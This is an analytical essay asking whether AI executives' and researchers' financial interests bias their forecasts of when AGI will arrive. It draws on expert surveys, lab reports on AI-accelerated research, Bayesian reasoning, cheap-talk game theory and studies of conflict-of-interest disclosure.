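Andreessen Horowitz has a financial reason to oppose strict AI regulation whether or not AGI is near. It has invested in Mistral, which publishes many of its models, and in OpenAI, whose value rises with expectations for AI. Strict rules would cost both companies money. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. OpenAI was saying that it knew how to build AGI, but the two backers did not have to agree about timelines to want the same laws.

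The firm and its allies also wanted Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Supporters of blocking state laws mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies and help China, which could be true regardless of when AGI arrives.

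### What changed in 2026

The administration's conduct became hard to reconcile with its advisers' claim that fears of powerful AI had been a distraction. In June 2026 it ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly out of concern about China. An official who really believed the advisers' claim would not have issued that order. Six months earlier, Trump had agreed to let Chinese customers buy the H200, which they could use to train their own models. An official could defend both decisions, since the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and its buyers needed approval.

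In September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, several industry leaders appeared at Salesforce's annual conference. Sam Altman called the break-in a terrifying wake-up call. *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei wanted companies to pace development, while Huang said that speed and safety could go together.

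Benioff dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity and would not say whether governments should regulate AI. He wanted courts to hold AI companies liable for harm, as they do car makers. The proposal would cost Salesforce less than it would cost the companies that build the models, though Salesforce could also face lawsuits over the AI agents it sells.

Trump had called predictions of doom exaggerated that weekend. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026).

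Opponents of regulation relied less on the argument that AGI was distant as the year went on. Huang said in January that "god AI" was nowhere in sight, in March that AGI had arrived, and in September that there was no need to slow down. His advice to governments did not change with his description of the technology. Mark Zuckerberg likewise kept arguing for openness after he shortened his timeline. In both cases, the forecast seems to have been one of several arguments available for a policy the company wanted anyway.

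### The cost of acting on a bad forecast

Skeptics are right that rules based on a mistaken forecast do harm, regardless of who makes the argument. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including friendly ones such as Switzerland and Poland. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. If AGI is decades away, the rule would have annoyed allies, slowed useful work in their hospitals and universities, and encouraged them to look for other suppliers. Repealing it later would not have brought back customers who had already spent three years switching to Huawei.

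A mistake in the other direction can be just as permanent, because a government can't recall chips it has allowed a company to ship.

The forecast therefore ought to affect the policy. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives soon enough for a rule to matter, *B* the harm that the rule would then prevent, and *C* its cost if AGI does not arrive in time. The rule is worth having if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

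If *p* is 50%, the harm prevented only has to exceed the cost, but at Krishna's upper limit of 1%, it has to be more than 99 times the cost. At that limit, mandatory outside audits that cost the industry $20 million a year would have to prevent about $2 billion of harm, and a ban on chip sales to China that cost $25 billion a year would have to prevent about $2.5 trillion. Someone who sincerely shares Krishna's forecast can therefore support the audits and oppose the ban, even with no financial stake in Nvidia.

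## Whether interests predict forecasts

Arvind Krishna's forecast that today's technology has at most a 1% chance of leading to AGI suits IBM's interests, just as Dario Amodei's forecast of AI that beats almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 suits Anthropic's. Such examples do little to prove that interests influence forecasts, because a critic can pick only the executives who fit. If interests do have an influence, people with a stake in one answer should favor it more than similar people without one, and their forecasts should shift when their stake changes.

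Shading affects what people say in public, so it should mostly disappear in a survey that keeps individual answers private, where a convenient answer brings no benefit. Motivated belief should appear in private answers too. Selection should produce a difference between groups but little change in what individuals believe, because employers and investors chose people who already held the view.

It is hard to find people who have different financial interests but are otherwise similar. Someone at OpenAI has a financial reason to expect AGI soon, but has also seen unreleased models and chosen to work there. If OpenAI's staff have shorter timelines than professors do, the cause could be their shares, their inside knowledge or the kind of person who applies to work there.

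### Three-quarters of whom?

Skeptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies. It polled 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

The question did not mention a date, so the answers measure skepticism about method rather than timelines. The question also covered all current approaches, although people often quote the result as a judgment on LLMs. "Current" meant the methods of early 2025 at the latest, before AI agents could do a day's programming or prove famous theorems.

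About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. They chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% figure therefore covers only people who cared enough about AGI to answer that part.

AAAI did not publish separate figures for academics and company researchers, so readers can't tell from its survey whether the two groups disagreed. Suppose the people who answered had the same mix of employers as the whole sample. The total would then be 76% if 80% of academics and others but only 59% of company researchers doubted scaling, and also if 76% of both groups did.

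### What academics stand to gain

Professors don't usually own shares that depend on AGI, but they have other interests. LLMs displaced research programs that many of them had spent decades on, such as programming computers to reason with explicit facts and rules. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought that such *symbolic* methods would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The chapter's chairs, who work on these methods, note that formal reasoning is "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI and suggest that researchers do more to publicize its successes. If LLMs stall, students and funding may return to this work.

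Academics also have less computing power than companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Around 70% of new AI PhDs in North America were going into industry by 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A professor who cannot train a frontier model has reason to hope that the next advance will be an idea testable on a few machines. Ilya Sutskever has the same reason, because his start-up can't outspend Google.

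Academic interests can also favor short timelines. A professor who wants the government to pay for a national computing center has a stronger case if ministers expect powerful AI soon, and many professors advise AI companies or found their own. The specialists in symbolic methods may be right about part of the problem, since the proof-checking software behind the long proofs of 2026 is a symbolic method.

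### Surveys that ask for a year

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a late 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 people who answered gave a combined 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was thirteen years earlier than the equivalent date in the group's 2022 survey, which was conducted before ChatGPT's release.

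The wording of the question affected forecasts much more than the extra year did. When AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, the combined answer was 2116, nearly seventy years later than the answer for tasks, though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) describes an earlier survey in which researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. Financial interests seem unlikely to explain that 44-year gap. With so much variation from other causes, a survey could easily fail to detect a five-year bias caused by financial interests.

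*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed 170 people from four groups with different commitments in 2012 and 2013. Participants in a conference on AGI gave a median of 2040 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, while the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that people who specialize in AGI might be predisposed to expect it early. The conference participants were also the most likely to reply and made up 72 of the 170. Few people were getting rich from AGI research in 2012, so selection most likely explains the ten-year gap, since people who thought AGI was possible within their careers went to conferences about it.

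*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 49 researchers answered a survey in 2016 and again in 2019. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, even though companies had spent heavily on AI research in the meantime, which should have encouraged shorter timelines. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant, and the survey could have missed a real change in either direction.

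The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers whether the newer dates reflect progress or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. Researchers made the 2047 forecast in 2023, when that date was 24 years away.

### The panel that did compare industry with academia

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has surveyed the same panel of experts repeatedly since the summer of 2025. The panel began with 76 people from industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. There were also 60 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

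*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's comparison of these groups over the first three rounds, found hardly any systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the groups largely predicted similar futures.

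This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against the idea that working in the AI industry greatly changes what a person expects from AI. It is much weaker evidence about the companies with the most at stake, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 had assigned fast progress a probability ten percentage points higher than everyone else, the industry average would have risen by only 2.6 points. "Industry" also combines people whose employers want opposite things, so their leanings could cancel out.

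The panel differed much more from the people who run the companies. On average, its experts gave a 23% chance that a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels by 2030, would match reality best out of three scenarios. The institute agreed to correct its description of this figure after a reader pointed out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that respondents had been comparing scenarios. Company leaders, meanwhile, were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The people who reach the top of AI companies may be unusually optimistic, they may know more, or they may make bolder predictions in public than they would in a private survey. The panel's forecasts don't show which of these explanations is right.

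In its eighth round, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a system on sale that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

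The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that agreement never comes. Experts thought that agreement, if it came, had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives 40% and 60%, so the year with an even chance overall is about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers. The date is also for agreement among several hundred experts, which could come well after the technology, and 2050 is once again 24 years away.

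### When the interest changed

The cases from earlier sections are a rough test of whether people move when their stake does.

| Case | How the interest changed | What happened to the claim | Fits the account? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Nadella | From October 2025, less to lose if AGI arrived | He stayed skeptical | No | Some payments still depended on AGI until April 2026 |
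| Microsoft: Suleyman | From October 2025, free to build AGI | His forecasts became shorter | Yes | AI improved, and he began forecasting office work instead of AGI |
| Meta: Zuckerberg | Closed its best models, then reopened older ones | His timeline shortened throughout, while his account of the danger followed the policy | Timeline no, danger yes | AI improved, Llama fell behind and Chinese models spread |
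| LeCun | Raised $1.03 billion for an alternative to LLMs | He held the same view of LLMs as in 2022 | No | He left Meta, and gave an earlier date for his own method |
| Mensch | Went from resisting rules to seeking capital | He stressed how much Europe would lose without frontier AI | Partly | AI improved, and Washington cut off two of Anthropic's models |

AI was improving in all of these periods, so forecasts would probably have become shorter whatever happened to the speakers' interests. Suleyman's case is therefore weaker evidence than the "yes" suggests. The account would gain much more support from someone who became doubtful just as doubt became profitable, while most others were becoming more confident. Sutskever's turn against scaling comes closest, but new evidence appeared at about the time he started his company.

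Nadella and LeCun hardly changed their forecasts. Selection would produce this, but so would an honest opinion that new evidence had not changed. These people are also not a random sample, because reporters write about executives whose statements seem to match their contracts. This makes interests look like a better predictor of forecasts than they would in a complete list.

### Two laboratories report on themselves

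Companies also make claims about what AI is doing now, which readers can check sooner than forecasts. One of the most important for timelines concerns whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Some experts think this would cause an explosion in capabilities, so the Forecasting Research Institute devoted a round of its survey to the subject, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

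In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that AI was automating some parts of the work but people were still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also says that Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited its new model's above-trend score to more computing and investment in the organization.

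This finding suited some of Google DeepMind's interests but not others. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine learning research among the four areas where the company thinks severe risks are most likely to arise. Evidence of strong acceleration would have put pressure on it to add safeguards and explain itself to regulators. But the company also wanted to attract researchers and catch up with its rivals, so it would have liked to announce that its AI was building its successor. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the new Gemini model had tied with an Anthropic model on the capabilities index run by the research group Epoch AI, just behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

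Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, came close to doing that a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview appealed to people who want acceleration, whereas the safety report had reassured those who worry about it. Both statements may still be true. The article describes self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, and a good coding assistant does that without making the whole process much faster.

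In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" on schedule and was making strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028. It also reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organization. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts how long the agents run. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours making a discovery.

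OpenAI had a financial interest in reporting acceleration, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a laboratory whose products improve themselves is worth more. However, its reports also include several less flattering statements. In September, OpenAI warned that overall research would probably speed up less than the individual measures suggest. In November, it estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

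OpenAI had defined the "intern" as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to the November figures, agents working without help were failing at more than half of the tasks that would take a few hours. Human direction presumably explains much of the difference, and OpenAI alone decided how much direction an intern may have.

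The two companies' findings are compatible because they mostly measured different things. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 40 writing code and analyzing results and 60 waiting for training runs. If agents halve the 40, the project takes 80 days. OpenAI could report that its researchers' tasks took half as long, while DeepMind could report that it was producing models only 25% faster, a gain that might be hard to distinguish from the effect of buying more computers. Both reports would be accurate, so each company could choose the measure that suited it.

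### Predictions that have come due

The deadlines for some forecasts have passed. Elon Musk, who was raising money for his AI company, wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. It did not, at least by any definition that includes things people find easy. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. This was too early for the software industry as a whole, though by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. The deadline for his broader forecast, that AI will be better than almost everyone at almost everything, is the end of 2027.

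These errors fit the incentive account, because each man promised too much too soon, which served his interests. But OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern by September 2026 came true by the company's own measurements, and Amodei's forecast about code was off by perhaps a year. An investor who believed Amodei was closer to the truth than one who expected nothing of the kind before 2030.

Skeptics have been accurate about short deadlines. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whose books and newsletter criticize the industry's claims, correctly predicted in January 2025 that AGI would not arrive that year. Skeptics have done worse when they named things that LLMs could not do, as LeCun did with his example of an object on a table. In January 2025 LeCun told an audience in Davos that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. His forecast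 runs until early 2030, and after nearly two years LLMs are still at the center of all the leading systems.

The expert panel is a useful comparison because its members had no shared financial interest in slow progress. In the summer of 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. If the chance was the same every year, their forecast implied only about a 7% chance of success by then. In the spring of 2026 the median expert expected the best model to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that one of Anthropic's models reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

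Disinterested people can therefore make large mistakes too, and the company leaders' forecasts were a better guide to progress in mathematics. The panel's longer timelines for AI in general may still be right, since progress in mathematics may not carry over to work such as managing a hospital.

Some people have publicly changed their minds. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, argued that AGI was not imminent, mainly because models could not learn on the job as a new employee does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel may gain listeners when AI seems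 urgent, but that was equally true when Patel was more skeptical.

Demis Hassabis moved in the same direction. His estimate was five to ten years in August 2025 and two to three years in October 2026. Hassabis co-founded a laboratory that gains from short timelines and Patel did not, so their different interests can't easily explain why they both moved. Shared evidence can explain it, but they also talk to many of the same people, and opinions spread through a social circle even when nobody in it has a financial interest.

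### Stock analysts and drug trials

Other fields have much better data on how interests affect professional judgment. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. A company going public pays an investment bank, its *underwriter*, to organize the share sale. The bank also employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy, and it wants them to rate its clients favorably.

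Michaely and Womack found that the lead underwriter's analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at any other firm in the month after regulations first allowed them to comment. Over two years from the first day of trading, the shares they recommended underperformed those recommended by other firms' analysts by more than 50 percentage points. Investors were partly aware of the problem, since share prices rose 2.7% on an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% on anyone else's, but they did not fully allow for it.

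In medicine, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 earlier papers in a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. Their review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

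The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and were somewhat better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment. Lundh and his colleagues concluded that the bias came from something those checks don't detect. For example, a manufacturer can compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's and otherwise run the trial without flaws. An AI company has similar freedom when it chooses what to measure.

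Both studies found a clear effect, while the expert panel showed almost none. One possible reason is that an analyst's recommendation and a published trial are public and can earn an employer money, while a panelist's answer is private. If so, interests may influence what people announce more than what they believe. But the panel comparison was between whole professions, and only a few panelists had as direct an interest as an analyst rating a company that was paying the analyst's own bank.

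Michaely and Womack could also compare analysts who judged the same kinds of shares in the same months, and check their judgments against prices two years later. Researchers studying AGI forecasts can't do the same, because AGI will arrive only once, if it does, and forecasters differ in knowledge and temperament as well as in what they own. Selection complicates all three fields, since a company may hire the bank that already likes it best, and a manufacturer may pay for trials only of its most promising drugs. Neither study measures bias in years. Sponsored studies reach favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others, but nobody can calculate from that ratio how many years to add to Amodei's forecast or take off Krishna's.

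## How to discount an interested forecast

A financial interest can't make an argument wrong. C. S. Lewis called the habit of forgetting this "Bulverism" in an essay from the 1940s, which Futility Closet (2023) quotes at length. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who as a child hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent if they can explain why he holds his view.

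Lewis gives the example of someone who adds up their accounts and decides that they have plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can't check the total by studying the person's hopes, and has to "work through the sum". Wishful thinking may explain a mistake, but the friend has to find the mistake first. According to a passage quoted in a comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis thought that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

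Philosophers call the wider error the *genetic fallacy*, which means judging a claim by its origin when the origin is irrelevant to its truth. Several arguments about AGI are calculations that anyone can check. For example, Yann LeCun's formula for how errors build up in a long answer fails because models often correct themselves. The billion dollars he raised has no bearing on that flaw, and a critic who began with the money might never have found it.

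But people can't check everything. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay that defends some reasoning about origins, notes that someone who can't examine all the positions behind a move by the chess computer Deep Blue can still trust the move because they know how the program searches. People trust experts for similar reasons. Outsiders have to rely on the speaker's word when Dario Amodei's forecast depends partly on models Anthropic has not released, or when LeCun's depends on a researcher's sense of which ideas will work. The speaker's interest then matters because it is part of the process that produced the forecast.

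A reader should therefore check whatever part of a forecast is an argument, and discount only the part that depends on trust.

### What a convenient statement is worth

Bayes's rule gives the size of the discount:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds the reader gave a hypothesis before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds the reader should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

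Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is more than ten years away. A skeptic whose company benefits from a distant AGI then says "not soon". The reader judges that there was a 95% chance of hearing this if AGI is more than ten years away and an 85% chance if it is nearer. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, so the odds move from 1:1 to 1.12:1. The reader's probability that AGI is more than ten years away should therefore rise from 50% to 53%.

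Those probabilities follow from a simple model of the skeptic. Suppose that four times in five she says "not soon" because it serves her interest, and that otherwise she reports her own judgment, which is right three times in four. If AGI is far, the chance that she says "not soon" is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.95. If AGI is near, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.85. The two chances are close, even though her judgment is fairly good, because she seldom reports it.

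Now suppose the head of a company that is raising money on the promise of AGI says the same thing. The reader thinks there is a 40% chance he would say "not soon" if AGI is far and a 5% chance if it is near. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the reader's probability that AGI is far rises from 50% to about 89%. The 40% and 5% are both low because he usually has good reason to say something else. Their ratio is high because saying "not soon" could hurt his fundraising, so he is unlikely to say it on a hunch.

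The skeptic's usual forecast can be very weak evidence, but an unexpected "soon" from her can be strong evidence. If she has a 15% chance of saying "soon" when AGI is near and a 5% chance when it is far, a reader who started at 50% should move to 75% in favor of near. A reader who ignores her completely will miss this evidence.

She need not be dishonest for this to happen, because selection has the same effect. Her employer might have hired a different skeptic if she had been an enthusiast, in which case listeners would have heard "not soon" from whoever held the job. To judge how much her expertise counts for, a reader should look at what people with similar expertise believe, including those nobody hired to speak.

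### Three skeptics with one interest

Three skeptics who agree sound much more persuasive than one. If their statements were independent, the reader could multiply the three likelihood ratios (1.12 × 1.12 × 1.12 ≈ 1.40), which would move the reader to 58%.

Their statements are not independent if the same interest influences all three, as it might with three vendors who charge for each user of their software. In the extreme case, the interest again determines what they say four times in five, but now for all three at once, and otherwise all three report their own judgments. The chance that all of them say "not soon" is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75³, or 88%, if AGI is far, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25³, or 80%, if it is near. The likelihood ratio is 1.10, and the reader ends at 52%.

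That is slightly lower than for one skeptic alone, because complete agreement suggests that the skeptics' shared interest influenced their forecasts. Most real cases will fall between 52% and 58%, so three skeptics with a shared interest provide little more evidence than one. The same applies to three laboratory heads who all need investors to expect AGI.

### The same sum for an executive

An executive who predicts AGI soon often has better information than the skeptic. Suppose he has seen unreleased models and his private judgment is right nine times in ten, but four times in five he says "soon" whatever he believes, because he needs to raise money. He will then say "soon" 98% of the time if AGI is near and 82% of the time if it is far. The likelihood ratio is about 1.20, so his forecast moves a reader who thought near-term AGI was 50% likely to 54%.

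His better judgment has added only about one percentage point to the effect of the skeptic's word on the reader's estimate. If money determined what he says only 40% of the time, the two probabilities would be 94% and 46%, and the reader would move to 67%. An outsider with no stake who is right 75% of the time would move the reader further, to 75%, because an insider's knowledge helps the reader only to the extent that he is free to report it.

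A reader who treats the skeptic's and this executive's statements as independent would put the probability of near-term AGI at about 52%. The two statements almost cancel out, so the reader would do better to examine the arguments behind them.

### When speakers expect a discount

These calculations don't account for how speakers may choose their words with the discount in mind. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this problem for *cheap talk*, meaning claims that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener can't verify. In their model, a sender knows something the receiver does not, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both.

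In the standard example, the sender knows a number *m* between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The receiver chooses a number *y* and wants it to equal *m*. The sender wants it to equal *m* + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. Each of them loses the square of the distance from what they want:

receiver's loss = (*y* − *m*)²

sender's loss = (*y* − *m* − *b*)².

To apply this to AGI, let the scale from 0 to 1 stand for 0 to 40 years, and let *m* be a skeptic's honest estimate of when AGI will arrive. A bias of 1/20 means she wants listeners to expect it two years later than she does.

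Listeners can't simply subtract two years from whatever she says. If she expected them to, she would add four years, and they would learn to subtract four, and so on until her number meant nothing. But she can still communicate something by being vague. Suppose she says only which of several ranges her estimate falls in, and listeners assume the middle of that range. This works if someone whose estimate is exactly on the border between two ranges doesn't care which one she names. Her preferred answer, *mᵢ* + *b*, must then be halfway between the middles of the two ranges. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, works through the algebra. With the bias on the sender's side, the result is

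*mᵢ₊₁* − *mᵢ* = (*mᵢ* − *mᵢ₋₁*) + 4*b*.

Each range has to be 4*b* longer than the previous one, which is 0.2 when the bias is 1/20. Three ranges fill the scale with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the borders near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth won't fit, because the second, third and fourth would have to be more than 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 long, for a total of more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1.

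The most informative skeptic can therefore send three messages: AGI is less than about 5 years away, 5 to 19 years away, or further off than that. The first message is the least convenient for her and covers the narrowest range. For an executive with an equal bias toward early dates, the earliest range is the widest, and "soon" covers everything up to about 21 years.

If the bias is 1/4 (ten years on this scale) or larger, the second range would have to be at least one unit longer than the first. The scale is only one unit long, so there is room for only one range, and the receiver learns nothing from the sender's words.

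The model describes forecasters who deliberately shade their estimates, and it assumes that listeners know how large the bias is. Someone whose belief is sincere but motivated doesn't change her forecast because she expects listeners to discount it. If listeners knew that her estimate was always two years too late, they could correct it by subtracting two years. In practice, they don't know how large the error is or how much of it is deliberate.

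### People are more honest than the model, and more trusting

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the theory in a laboratory. A sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the sender's number, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose a higher one. As the theory predicts, the messages conveyed less information when the players' interests differed more.

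But the messages conveyed more information than the theory predicts. In one version, the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 4 too high, a bias so large that messages should have been worthless. Yet when senders in this version said "5", the true number averaged 3.25. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed them. A session of 31 rounds showed no clear sign that people learned to behave as the theory predicts. The result has held up well. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) say in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that people in such experiments persistently share more information than theory predicts.

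This is a good reason not to treat interested forecasts as noise. But participants in these experiments played for small sums and were not selected for their opinions, so it is less clear how much honesty to expect from a chief executive who has a communications department and billions of dollars at stake.

### Asking a second expert

A listener who distrusts one expert might consult another. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analyzed this in *A model of expertise* (2001). In their model, consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. One statement from each still won't reveal everything, but an extended debate with rebuttals can.

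A reader who has heard IBM's chief executive on the limits of AI would do better to hear next from someone at Anthropic than from another software vendor. A transcript of the IBM and Anthropic speakers answering each other would be more useful than separate interviews.

However, the second expert in the model has heard the first, and both know the truth, whereas no one knows when AGI will arrive. Two people with opposite interests can share a mistaken assumption, and rebuttal won't expose an error that neither has noticed. The listener also has to know which way each expert leans. This can be hard with someone like Mistral's chief executive, whose interest depends on his audience.

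### Whether it helps to declare an interest

People often propose *disclosure*, which means telling the audience about a conflict of interest so they can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make things worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment in which students guessed the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Guessers saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds and received written advice from another student, who had examined it closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guess was too high. The researchers told some guessers about this conflict of interest, in large bold type right under the advice, and hid it from others. Cain's dissertation, which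 has the same title, gives the averages.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their advice by another $4. Guessers who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, and that difference could have been due to chance. Their guesses were less accurate, and they seem to have earned less as a result.

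Cain suggests two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected guessers to discount the advice and raised it to compensate, as in the cheap-talk model. Or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore investigated both explanations in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

The jars were an imperfect test because students tended to underestimate their contents. After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered and so less accurate. A second experiment used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time guessers discounted the advice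 significantly more after disclosure, but the effects on people's earnings were similar to those in the jar experiment.

Researchers still disagree about how general this is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, say that some experiments find benefits from disclosure, but that many of those experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied coin-jar advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Reputation probably protects less against bad AGI forecasts, because an executive who names a date ten years away may have retired before anyone can check it.

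A warning may also fail because a number people have heard pulls their own estimates toward it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students about quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that whoever made the suggestion wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestion still influenced them, and the warnings had no significant effect. Anyone who wants to judge an executive's forecast of AGI by 2027 should therefore write down their own estimate before hearing it.

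### Discounting too much

Readers can also discount too much. The simplest way is to treat a convenient statement as evidence *against* itself. In the first example, the skeptic's interest made her statement almost worthless as evidence, but it still raised the reader's estimate from 50% to 53%. Her statement should lower the estimate only if she were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true. This could be true of a laboratory whose research has stalled, which may promise AGI more loudly than one whose research is going well because it needs money more urgently. But a critic needs evidence of this and can't infer it from the speaker's interest alone.

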